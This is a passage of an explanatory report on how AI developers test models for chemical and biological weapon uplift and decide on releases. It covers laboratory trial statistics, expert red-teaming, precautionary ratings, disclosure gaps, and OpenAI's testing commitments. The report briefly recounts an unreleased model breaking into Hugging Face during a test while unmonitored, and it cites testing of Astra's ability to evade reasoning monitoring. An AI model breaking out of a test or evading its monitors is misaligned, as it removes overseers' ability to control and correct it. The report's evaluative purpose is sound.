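About 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% power if the planning assumption had been right, but the low success rate made the trial much less sensitive. With five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed at least 13, or 17%, for a significant result. Because both counts vary by chance, a true rate of 17% would often have produced a gap too small to be significant. The true success rate with models would have had to be near 22%, more than three times the rate with the internet alone, to give the trial an 80% chance of a significant result.

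Hong and colleagues' own estimates of the trial's statistical power are somewhat higher. They calculate that it had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (a success rate of about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (about 17.5%). By either calculation, the trial would probably have missed a model that doubled a novice's chance of success.

The trial could still rule out very large effects. If 27% of novices with models could complete the core tasks, as the panel forecast, about 21 of the 77 should have done so, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be about one in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. A fivefold uplift here would have meant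 a success rate of 33%, which this trial would almost certainly have detected. The trial could easily have missed a twofold uplift, which could still matter if many people tried.

### Missing skill or bad advice

One explanation for the result is that a chatbot can't teach manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and video demonstrations may suit laboratory technique better than text. But more than half of the people who had only the internet learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected for a task that supposedly depends on tacit knowledge.

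Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the group with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could have helped a model find the fault. But participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so asking more questions would probably not have been enough.

The models also gave wrong advice. People who used them requested materials for the DNA task sooner than the other group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to see how much the wrong advice mattered. It focuses on choosing DNA pieces and a way to join them, a part of the task that people can do entirely at a computer.

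In the original analysis, 56 participants with models had passed the selection step, and only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed in the laboratory. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones, so their failures did not necessarily reflect a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, which makes the success rate for the practical work 12 out of 29, or 41%. That rate may be too optimistic for the whole group, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

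Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the older models performed worse with badly written prompts. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that lab inexperience is a weak defence against misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, and neither replaces a trial. Participants in the 2025 trial used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in the last weeks. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

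Such trials are slow to organise. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposed running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. He thought this would be safe only if a developer could still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is not possible once anyone can download the model.

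### How experts test a model

OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent show who carries out expert red-teaming and how they record their judgements.

OpenAI invited seven people with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. They tried tasks from their own field, such as retrieving technical information or using biological software. In a survey afterward, they scored how well the agent had done, how much they thought it would help users of different skill levels, and how it compared with other models and resources.

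The experts rated the agent's success on the tasks they attempted at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They found it close to a specialist at answering questions and weaker at tasks that involved operating software. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and incorrect details from the agent could set back even someone with some experience by months.

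To test whether the model could help create novel threats, OpenAI worked with biosecurity and chemistry experts at Signature Science, a company that does national security work. The experts wrote scenarios, worked through them with the model and rated each conversation against OpenAI's risk thresholds. They rated none as Critical. They found that the model could summarise published research, but that it gave no significant help beyond existing resources in designing a new threat that was both feasible and dangerous.

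Two virologists from SecureBio, with six and ten years' experience of highly dangerous viruses, also spent about ten hours with the agent. They noticed that it was better than earlier models at finding obscure publications and could handle several connected requests at once. Separate questions would probably have missed the second ability. During SecureBio's wider testing, the agent's behaviour apparently changed, and it began to answer after one short step of reasoning, which lowered some of its scores. Hands-on testing is harder to repeat after such a change than an automated test, because developers have to bring the same experts back.

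The experts at Signature Science and the seven experts OpenAI invited judged their own conversations with the models, without a control group. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts instead graded other people's work against a fixed rubric, without knowing who had used GPT-4. Their scores are easier to compare, but can reflect only the kinds of help the rubric's writers thought of.

### How much weight expert judgement can bear

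Expert opinion matters most at the upper thresholds. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The outside reviewers who questioned the computing budget of Anthropic's RNA test said that most of the case for "not CB-2" depended on weaknesses people had found while using the model. It showed poor strategic judgement, lacked expert-level ideas and gave technical advice with misplaced confidence.

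The reviewers think fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these assessments. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons, judging how much the model would help and whether the results were feasible. The trials described above all concerned biology, so these three experts' opinions make up much of the published evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could help an expert team with a novel chemical weapon.

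A sample of three experts can easily miss something. Suppose one in four qualified chemists would find serious help in the model, perhaps because it is strong in their specialty. The chance that none of three randomly chosen chemists would find it is 42% (0.75^3). With seven chemists it would be 13%, and with 11 about 4%. The reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but asked the company to recruit more experts.

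For the same reason, a positive finding deserves more weight than a negative one. If one chemist shows that the model solved a problem that had held back specialists, others can check the solution, and it doesn't matter that two colleagues found nothing. If all three find nothing, the model may be unable to help, or they may have asked about the wrong things.

Experts may also overestimate how much a model would help a novice, because they themselves know how to phrase a question and can spot a bad answer. The laboratory trial is a rare check on such estimates. The panel had forecast a gain of 15 percentage points, but the result was slightly negative. The seven experts who tested ChatGPT agent expected beginners to struggle with practical skills and the model's mistakes, and participants in the trial had trouble with both. Experts therefore seem more reliable at identifying where a model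 helps or fails than at estimating how much it raises a novice's chance of success.

There is no good substitute yet for testing by experts at the upper thresholds. Experts can follow up a surprising answer and judge whether an idea is plausible when the problem has no known solution, which a fixed test can't do. A trial of whether models help expert teams design novel weapons would be much harder to run than one with novices, according to METR. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in new research is hard to define, and the work would need closer oversight.

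Red-teaming is also much cheaper than a laboratory trial. OpenAI's seven experts spent a total of 21 to 35 hours with ChatGPT agent, so a developer could afford many more experts for a small part of $1.9 million. Red-teaming is limited more by how few people understand these weapons than by money, and their assessments take time. The outside reviewers warn that such assessments may become impractical as models improve faster and developers have less time to test each one.

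Adding more experts would not remove the subjectivity, but a developer could reduce it by giving specialists harmless research problems, letting only some of them use the model, and having other specialists grade the results without knowing who had used it. The problems would have to be similar enough to weapons work to be informative without being dangerous themselves. Developers face the same difficulty when they choose biological design tasks.

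## How results become a release decision, and who can check it

To decide whether to release a model, the developer first judges which capability level the evidence supports, and then whether the safeguards are good enough for that level. Both decisions involve judgement, and no test score alone determines the outcome. Outsiders see only some of the evidence.

### From scores to a classification

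OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology and chemistry because the model exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests for that level. OpenAI called this a precaution and said that laboratory studies with people might eventually change the conclusion. It decided that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical because the model crossed none of the Critical thresholds.

The Astra card doesn't specify how many passes would settle either question. A model above one or two of the four thresholds would be harder to classify. The thresholds are only indicative, so OpenAI can weigh such a result against red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory studies, but readers can't predict its decision from the scores.

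OpenAI can also treat a model as High without believing that it probably is. Suppose *p* is the probability that the model really can help novices in the way the threshold describes, *L* is the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it can, and *C* is the cost of the safeguards, including the harmless requests they block. The safeguards are worth having if

*p* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 50 times as large as *C*, precaution is the better choice whenever *p* is above 2%.

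The drawback is that readers can learn very little about *p* from the label. OpenAI gave its agent the same precautionary label in the *ChatGPT agent* card, published 14 months before Astra's release. The label would be the same whether OpenAI thought the risk had risen sharply between the two releases or hardly at all.

Laboratory studies could reduce the uncertainty, but they would have to be much larger than the one Active Site ran in 2025. If 6.6% of novices using only the internet completed the core tasks, as in that study, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is roughly four times as many as took part. Developers would probably release several new models before such a trial ended, so the precautionary label is likely to last, whatever the actual risk from any one model.

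### What each level requires

For a model at the High level, OpenAI must have security controls against theft during development and safeguards against misuse before release. It needs both because someone who stole the model could run it without OpenAI's classifiers or account bans.

At the Critical level, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and to helping improve public policy and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI has not rated any of its main models Critical in biology, but Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity gives an idea of what the level involves. OpenAI encrypted copies of the model, restricted its use inside the company at first, monitored everything it did with tools, and paused work that didn't comply. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing.

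A precautionary High rating is therefore much less disruptive for a developer than a precautionary Critical one. OpenAI already has safeguards for High models and can reuse them, while a Critical finding in biology could stop a project. This gives a developer a reason to want stronger evidence before accepting a Critical rating, even though the possible harm is greater. OpenAI did accept that rating for Astra in cybersecurity, despite this incentive.

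According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend that the company's leadership approve a deployment, or it can ask for more evaluation or stronger protection. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model can advance to each new stage. It has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's own behaviour rather than concerns about biology.

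A release decision also covers who can use a model and with what safeguards. GPT-Rosalind-6, the biology model that shares Astra's weights, also has a High rating. According to Infobae, OpenAI offers it only to organisations that can show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use and control over access. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs an experiment or a publication. OpenAI therefore released the same capabilities in two ways, relying more on refusals for Astra and more on vetting customers for Rosalind.

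### When a developer relies on an earlier assessment

Anthropic often compares a new model with one it has already assessed. If it judged the earlier model's risk acceptable and the new model is no more capable, it holds that the new model adds no further risk. It therefore skipped expert red-teaming and uplift trials for Claude Opus 5 after assessing Claude Mythos 5.

The argument saves a lot of scarce expert time, and it is sound if its assumptions hold. It requires the new model to be no better than the old one at anything that matters for weapons, not just on average. Scores on two biology tests can move in opposite directions, as Astra's did, so a general ranking of models could hide a gain in the one skill an attacker lacks.

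The safeguards and the audience also have to be comparable. If a company gives a model to 50 vetted laboratories and later releases an equally capable one to the public, the second release greatly expands what most people can do with AI.

Small gains can also add up unnoticed, as OpenAI recognised with ChatGPT agent. Suppose a test can't reliably detect a gain of less than five points, and four successive models each score three points higher than the one before. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor could call every one "no more capable", although the last scores 12 points higher than the original. Comparing each new model with the last one that had a full assessment would avoid this.

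Even when the comparison is right, any doubt about the old model also applies to the new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called that judgement much less clear than it had been for earlier models. If there was a 10% chance that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, the comparison shows only that the chance for Opus 5 is no more than 10%.

Anthropic did run new tests, both automated and with experts, on the later Claude Mythos 5.1.

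### The dispute over o1-preview

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before it answers. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, up from "low" for GPT-4o. It had found that o1-preview could help trained experts plan an attack, but said the model could not meaningfully help novices, who would still need hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. A "medium" rating required no special safeguards, while a "high" rating would have stopped the release until OpenAI had reduced the risk.

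OpenAI was preparing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model before the study was finished. It relied on three multiple-choice tests for evidence about laboratory skill. An outside researcher argued later that year that the results did not establish OpenAI's conclusion. A substitute test can rule out a dangerous ability only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. Passing such a test doesn't show whether the model can do the real task.

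The table gives the scores on which the argument rests. Some come from a version of o1-preview that was still in training.

| Test | o1-preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 81% (final version) | Experts with internet access: about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% (near-final version) | GPT-4o: 66.7%; OpenAI gave no human score |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA) | 39.4% (near-final version) | Experts: 60%; guessing: 20% |

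On ProtocolQA, o1-preview did about as well as the experts, so it had not failed. On the tacit-knowledge test, nobody could tell whether it had failed, because OpenAI had not published a human score. OpenAI has since reported that an expert at the 80th percentile scores 63% on this test. If the questions have stayed the same, o1-preview had already scored above that.

Only the Cloning Scenarios result showed a clear gap. With 41 questions, o1-preview's score has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the 21-point gap is probably real. But the experts had specialised DNA software that the model lacked, and they could break each problem into parts. The US government's AI Safety Institute later gave o1-preview some biological software and found no clear effect on its score, which makes the software a less likely explanation for the gap. The test was also designed to measure help for professional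 biologists, so a model could fail it and still be useful to a beginner.

The researcher also pointed out that a model's score alone can understate what a person achieves with it. On an earlier set of long biology questions, GPT-4o seemed to score close to zero by itself, yet novices' scores rose from 20–30% to 50–70% when they used it. The comparison is uncertain because the figures come from different OpenAI reports, and the company may have changed the questions or the scoring between reports.

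At least two of the three published tests could not support OpenAI's conclusion about novices, as critics said. This does not show that o1-preview was dangerous. The conclusion may well have been right, since the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear uplift from newer and stronger models.

Over the following year, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA to a short-answer format, added TroubleshootingBench and published a threshold for each test. It also changed how it handles unclear evidence. In 2024, it released o1-preview with a rating below "high", although it had not ruled out that the model could help novices. With ChatGPT agent, it treated a similar uncertainty as a reason to apply the safeguards.

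### The report that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating

A developer can also lower a precautionary rating. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI lowered its rating for GPT-5. In summer 2025, the company flagged the model internally as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers.

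OpenAI's own documents support the first part of this account. In its GPT-5 card of August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution, so the high rating was public as well as internal. The reported reduction is harder to confirm. OpenAI still rates Astra and its other recent models as High in its 2026 cards, but those cards don't show whether it changed the rating for GPT-5 itself.

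The newspaper and the system cards may also be describing different ratings. OpenAI classifies a model's capability separately from the likelihood of severe harm in actual use, which it estimates with safeguards taken into account. If the safeguards improved during the autumn, OpenAI could have lowered its risk estimate without changing the High classification. Lowering the classification would matter much more, because the duty to have High-level safeguards depends on it.

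Lowering a rating could be reasonable if new evidence showed that a precaution was unnecessary. But problematic answers found after release would be a reason to keep the rating or improve the safeguards, unless OpenAI had other evidence that outweighed them. A dated note on GPT-5 explaining any rating change, like those in the Astra card's change log, would let readers check the newspaper's account.

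### What the published reports leave out

Most outside readers can check a decision only through the developer's report. Reed and colleagues used a checklist called STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) to measure how much three 2025 reports disclosed. The checklist includes how a test relates to a threat, who graded it, what help the model had and how well people scored. Two analysts usually assessed each test separately, and all three authors then settled any disagreements. The authors also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

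At least one of the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria in full or in part, and eight of those in full for at least one test. No single report came close to that combined standard:

- OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, at least in part, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk.
- Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test.
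- Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

Companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. For example, Google DeepMind was the only one of the three to give error ranges for its virology scores, but it did not give human scores, as the other two did.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. The reports lacked example questions and full details of how the testers had drawn out the model's best performance. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the testers failed to draw it out. None of the three companies specified in concrete terms what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. This omission matters most for the release decision, because a company that hasn't named such a result in advance can explain away any score.

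Reed and colleagues chose companies whose reports were already among the most detailed, so their findings probably overstate how well the industry reports its tests. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little to compare. STREAM also leaves out uplift trials and red-teaming, which developers rely on most at the upper thresholds. All three reports predate the checklist, and later ones may do better. For its tests at the High level, the Astra card gives the number of questions and a threshold based on human scores.

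### Who gets to test the model

Even a full report covers only what the developer chose to measure. An independent evaluator can run its own tests, as SecureBio did on several versions of Astra before release.

OpenAI decided what SecureBio's results meant for Astra's classification, and SecureBio had no power to delay the release, so its work was not an audit of the decision. Outside results can also need correction. OpenAI changed one of SecureBio's scores for Astra only slightly, but it did so almost two months after the model's release.

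Governments also have testing bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. Reed and colleagues note that several developers share more about their evaluations with these institutes than they publish. Officials can therefore see dangerous details that a public report has to leave out, but everyone else has little to check.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra for a different risk, whether it could evade monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. In long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries the institute was meant to receive were missing. The institute found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it made no claim about whether the model could be monitored overall. Access to a model before release can still be too brief or incomplete to answer the main question.

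Outside reviewers called it highly concerning that nobody independent appeared to have assessed Claude Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risk. Anthropic had given other organisations a near-final version to study different dangers, such as the model's ability to act autonomously, but disclosed no comparable work on chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but thought it needed an independent check, because it relied largely on subjective evidence and Anthropic was less confident than before.

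The complaint concerns what Anthropic disclosed, so private testing may have taken place. A developer also has reasons to limit who sees evidence about novel weapons, because it is dangerous to share and few people are qualified to judge it. But at minimum, the reviewers asked only that an outside assessor see all the private evidence behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. This would not require a second round of testing. SecureBio had already described an assessment of this kind in a report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, so the idea is practical.

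Such a reviewer could catch a selective summary or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. It would be less likely to notice that a test was missing, so separate access to the model is still valuable. For Mythos 5.1, the reviewers also noted that Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

### What the law requires

These evaluations are largely voluntary at the US federal level. Antena 3's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that federal law doesn't require AI companies to block requests for help with biological weapons or report them to the police. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies say they work closely with the government before releasing new models.

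The government can still intervene. According to Antena 3, the Commerce Department restricted the use of two Anthropic models abroad, and Anthropic responded by suspending all access to them. The government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic said it had blocked the ways users were getting around the safeguards. Officials gained influence over a release, but no general duty to test models or have them audited came out of it.

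California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help with chemical and biological weapons. The summary must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

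The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It doesn't require a particular biology test or set a passing score. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, even if the developer hasn't invited it to.

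## What OpenAI's claim to evaluate all its models covers

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and that experts judged some of its answers accurate. OpenAI told the newspaper that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and evaluates them for safety before release. OpenAI's own rules don't promise that every model will go through tests like the ones it ran on GPT-6 Astra, although someone reading its statement in an article about biological weapons would probably assume so. Its published results show that some models get fewer tests than others.

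### What OpenAI said

*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) gives the statement in roughly this form. Pearl was paraphrasing the Journal, which had apparently rephrased part of what a spokesperson told it. Other outlets also reported the remark about evaluations without quoting it, so these accounts do not establish OpenAI's exact words.

The accounts also differ on how much OpenAI claimed. DonanımHaber's Turkish article, *Wall Street Journal*, reports that all new models go through comprehensive safety tests before release. RBC-Ukraine reports that each new version goes through a multi-level safety assessment. Newsit's Greek article, *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*, mentions extensive safety checks before each new release. Pearl's paraphrase does not include "all" or "each".

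The Journal's article may contain a word like "all", or the other outlets may have added it because "we evaluate our models before release" sounds like a statement about every model. People use such sentences loosely. A baker who says "we taste our cakes before we sell them" could mean every recipe or every batch, and she might still consider the sentence true if one tray had gone out untasted.

OpenAI had made similar statements before. In a list of safety practices for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it evaluates model safety before release, following its Preparedness Framework and its voluntary commitments. A year later, it filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In it, OpenAI says it assesses risks before deployment, including chemical and biological ones, "as described in our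 Preparedness Framework". In its November 2026 post on managing risk, OpenAI describes evaluating models and safeguards at each stage from research to external deployment, but the post is only about frontier AI (the most advanced systems).

The Seoul and OECD statements both rely on the Preparedness Framework, so the framework's rule on scope determines which models OpenAI has promised to test for chemical and biological risks.

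### Which models the rules cover

The framework does not apply to every model. Under the version of April 2025, OpenAI applies it to any new or updated deployment that meets two conditions. The deployment must have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and no existing Safeguards Report (OpenAI's internal account of its protections) may already deal with the risks at that threshold. OpenAI gives four kinds of example:

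- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally
- AI agents that substantially advance what such systems can do, including important ones that only its own staff use
- significant changes in how it offers an existing model, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune it (train it further for their own purposes)
- incremental updates and distilled models (models trained on another model's output) whose capabilities have risen unexpectedly.

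The two conditions, read literally, would leave out some very capable models. Suppose a new model will certainly reach High, but OpenAI's report on an earlier High model already covers the risks. The new model doesn't meet the second condition, yet the first example includes it if it is a frontier model. OpenAI seems to follow the example in practice, since it ran its biology tests on Astra more than a year after it first put High-level safeguards in place. But the framework names o1 and o3 as frontier models without defining the term, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. An outsider can't tell from the text whether the rules apply to a mid-sized model.

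The last example is partly circular. The framework requires testing only if an update has become unexpectedly capable, but finding that out requires testing. OpenAI must therefore run a quicker check first or rely on a forecast, and its forecasts can be wrong. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. That mistake involved cybersecurity, but OpenAI relies on similar judgements to decide which models need the biology tests.

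The framework also counts deployments, while OpenAI's public statement is about models. Astra and the biology model GPT-Rosalind-6 are arguably one model because they have the same weights, but they are clearly separate deployments. Counting deployments makes more sense for preventing misuse, because the risk depends on who can use the weights and under what safeguards.

Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, including those under California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. These laws define the models they cover largely by the computing used in training. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. A model trained with less computing may fall outside this framework even if it is good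 at biology, although the Preparedness Framework could still apply to it.

The legal framework sets a lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of casualties. A small chemical attack could therefore count as a severe harm under the legal framework but not under OpenAI's.

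Neither framework covers models that other people make from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how someone could train a second model on a frontier model's outputs without permission. The second model may gain some of the original's abilities without its safeguards. It isn't one of OpenAI's models, so even a promise to evaluate all of them would not apply to it.

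### Which tests a covered model gets

OpenAI must run its automated capability tests on every model the Preparedness Framework covers. For biology, these include the troubleshooting questions and the design tasks. More expensive work, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study, is optional. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend taking no further action.

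Outside testing is also conditional. OpenAI will work with independent evaluators if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". It sets similar conditions for outside tests of its safeguards. Two models can therefore complete the required process with very different amounts of evidence. One might have only automated scores, while SecureBio also tested Astra and four private companies attacked its safeguards.

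OpenAI also runs safety tests that have little to do with weapons. It told the OECD that it evaluates fairness and product-specific risks in addition to the dangers in the Preparedness Framework. A model that has passed only tests on hate speech, violence and illicit advice has still been "evaluated for safety" in the ordinary sense, even if nobody has asked it about laboratory biology.

### Which version OpenAI tests

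When OpenAI says it evaluated "the model," it could mean any of several versions, because tests of capability, refusals and safeguards each require a different one.

Early testing involves additional versions of a model. OpenAI told the OECD that more than 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, before launch, with access to several snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. In its Seoul statement, OpenAI had mentioned more than 70 outside experts for the same model. Neither number shows how many people tested the released version, or how many of the testers knew biology.

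Further testing can also change the conclusion about a model. In August 2026, OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company then gathered more evidence, ran more evaluations and concluded that Astra had reached that level. If OpenAI had stopped after the first assessment, it could still have said truthfully that it had evaluated Astra, but its conclusion would have been less certain.

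Safeguards can also change between releases. OpenAI ran an automated test of whether attackers could recover the private reasoning a model writes before it answers. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. The test was about copying models, not biology, and both the model and its safeguards had changed. But the difference is large enough to show why a result for one combination of model and safeguards shouldn't be applied to another.

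### Updates after launch

OpenAI's rules for updates leave it more discretion. Under the legal framework, it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. It uses the results to decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new version of its report on the model.

OpenAI makes a firmer commitment for models covered by the EU's AI Act. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for accepting a model's risks, it will carry out a risk assessment and update the report as appropriate. Further training, new uses of the model and serious incidents could all be reasons to do so.

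OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

These rules are sensible if the lighter checks are good at detecting changes. Suppose one of a company's updates each year makes its model unexpectedly better at biology. If the lighter checks catch four out of five such changes, the company will miss one about every five years. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify which tests its lighter checks include or how often they would miss a real change, so readers can't make this calculation for OpenAI.

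### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI can test a model without publishing the results. In its Preparedness Framework, it promises to publish information about its tests for "major deployments", a term it does not define. When the framework came out, The Decoder described a broader plan, in which OpenAI would release its reports with each new model launch. The difference matters most for smaller models, which are likely to get the least testing and whose launches may not count as major deployments.

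In the legal framework, which is more specific, OpenAI says it documents its results in a formal report for every model in scope and publishes details in a system card or "other reporting" when the model launches. A short entry on a web page could count as other reporting, so this does not guarantee a full system card.

OpenAI may therefore have run the tests on a model that has no card, but its general assurance doesn't show that it ran any particular test. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, although the company may withhold very sensitive information. Outsiders can see only what OpenAI and its evaluators publish.

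### How the claim fits particular releases

The table compares several of OpenAI's releases and its rules for updates. The tests of GPT-6 Sol and Luna are in an appendix that OpenAI added to the Astra card.

| Release | Tests OpenAI reports or promises | What is missing or lighter | Where OpenAI publishes the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Biology troubleshooting and design, refusals, jailbreaks and safeguards; outside tests by SecureBio | Separate chemistry capability tests | Its own system card |
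| GPT-6 Sol | Biology troubleshooting and design; jailbreaks | Separate chemistry capability tests | Appendix to the Astra card |
| GPT-6 Luna | Biology troubleshooting, refusals and jailbreaks | Design tests; separate chemistry capability tests | Appendix to the Astra card |
| Smaller GPT-5 models | General safety tests | The card's High rating is for the main reasoning model | Appendix to the GPT-5 card |
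| gpt-oss (open weights) | Biology tests on a version of the larger model fine-tuned for misuse | OpenAI's classifiers and account bans can't protect downloaded copies | Its own model card |
| GPT-4.1 | No system card, reportedly | No card in which to check for biology tests | Reportedly no card at launch |
| Updates after launch | Lighter evaluations at OpenAI's discretion | The full set, unless the risk appears to have changed materially | A revised report, if OpenAI decides one is needed |

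Luna is the clearest example of a model that received only part of the biology set, because OpenAI gave it the troubleshooting tests but not the design tests. GPT-6 Sol is also smaller than Astra, but OpenAI gave it both kinds of test. The amount of testing therefore varied even among models released within weeks of each other.

The GPT-5 card focuses on the two main models and puts evaluations of the smaller ones in an appendix. OpenAI treated the main reasoning model as High, a rating it reportedly lowered later in 2025. That rating alone doesn't show whether OpenAI ran the same biology tests on the smaller models.

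OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025 for anyone to download. They were less capable than GPT-5, but OpenAI tested them more severely in one respect. It reported fine-tuning the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and finding that it still did not reach High. The Preparedness Framework calls for this kind of test when OpenAI releases a model's weights, because users can then retrain the model themselves.

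OpenAI's claim to evaluate all its models is hard to check, as GPT-4.1 illustrates. OpenAI reportedly released the model in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In the same week, the company published the current Preparedness Framework and filed its OECD report. OpenAI may still have tested GPT-4.1 before release, but if it published no system card, readers lack the document that would normally show which tests it ran.

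### A weak and a strong reading

The claim that OpenAI evaluates all its models can mean two quite different things. On a weak reading, every model gets at least one safety test before release. On a strong reading, every model gets the full set of chemical and biological tests. If *m* stands for any released model and *t* for a test, the difference is:

Weak: for every *m*, there is some safety test *t* that OpenAI ran on *m*.

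Strong: for every *m* and every *t* in the full chemical and biological set, OpenAI ran *t* on *m*.

The strong reading is false because Luna is missing four tests, and even one missing test would disprove it. Even Astra satisfies it only if "chemical and biological" means only biological, because OpenAI reports no separate chemistry capability tests.

The public record supports the weak reading but does not fully prove it. Only a model that OpenAI released without any safety test would disprove this reading, and the record contains no clear example. OpenAI's standing statements describe testing every model as its policy, and the cards confirm that it tested the models they cover. For a release without published results, such as GPT-4.1 at its launch, readers have to take OpenAI's word.

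Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model should get the automated tests. This commitment falls between the two readings, and it is more informative than the weak one because the tests include biology. But OpenAI decides which models are covered, and Luna's results show that it doesn't always run every automated test on a model it evaluates.

As Pearl relays it, OpenAI's statement to the Journal is consistent with the weak reading, so there is no good reason to call it false. But readers of an article about biological weapons are likely to assume that a safety evaluation included biology, so the statement sounds more reassuring than it is. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing a list of its released models and the biology and chemistry tests it ran on each.

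### Why OpenAI tests weaker models less

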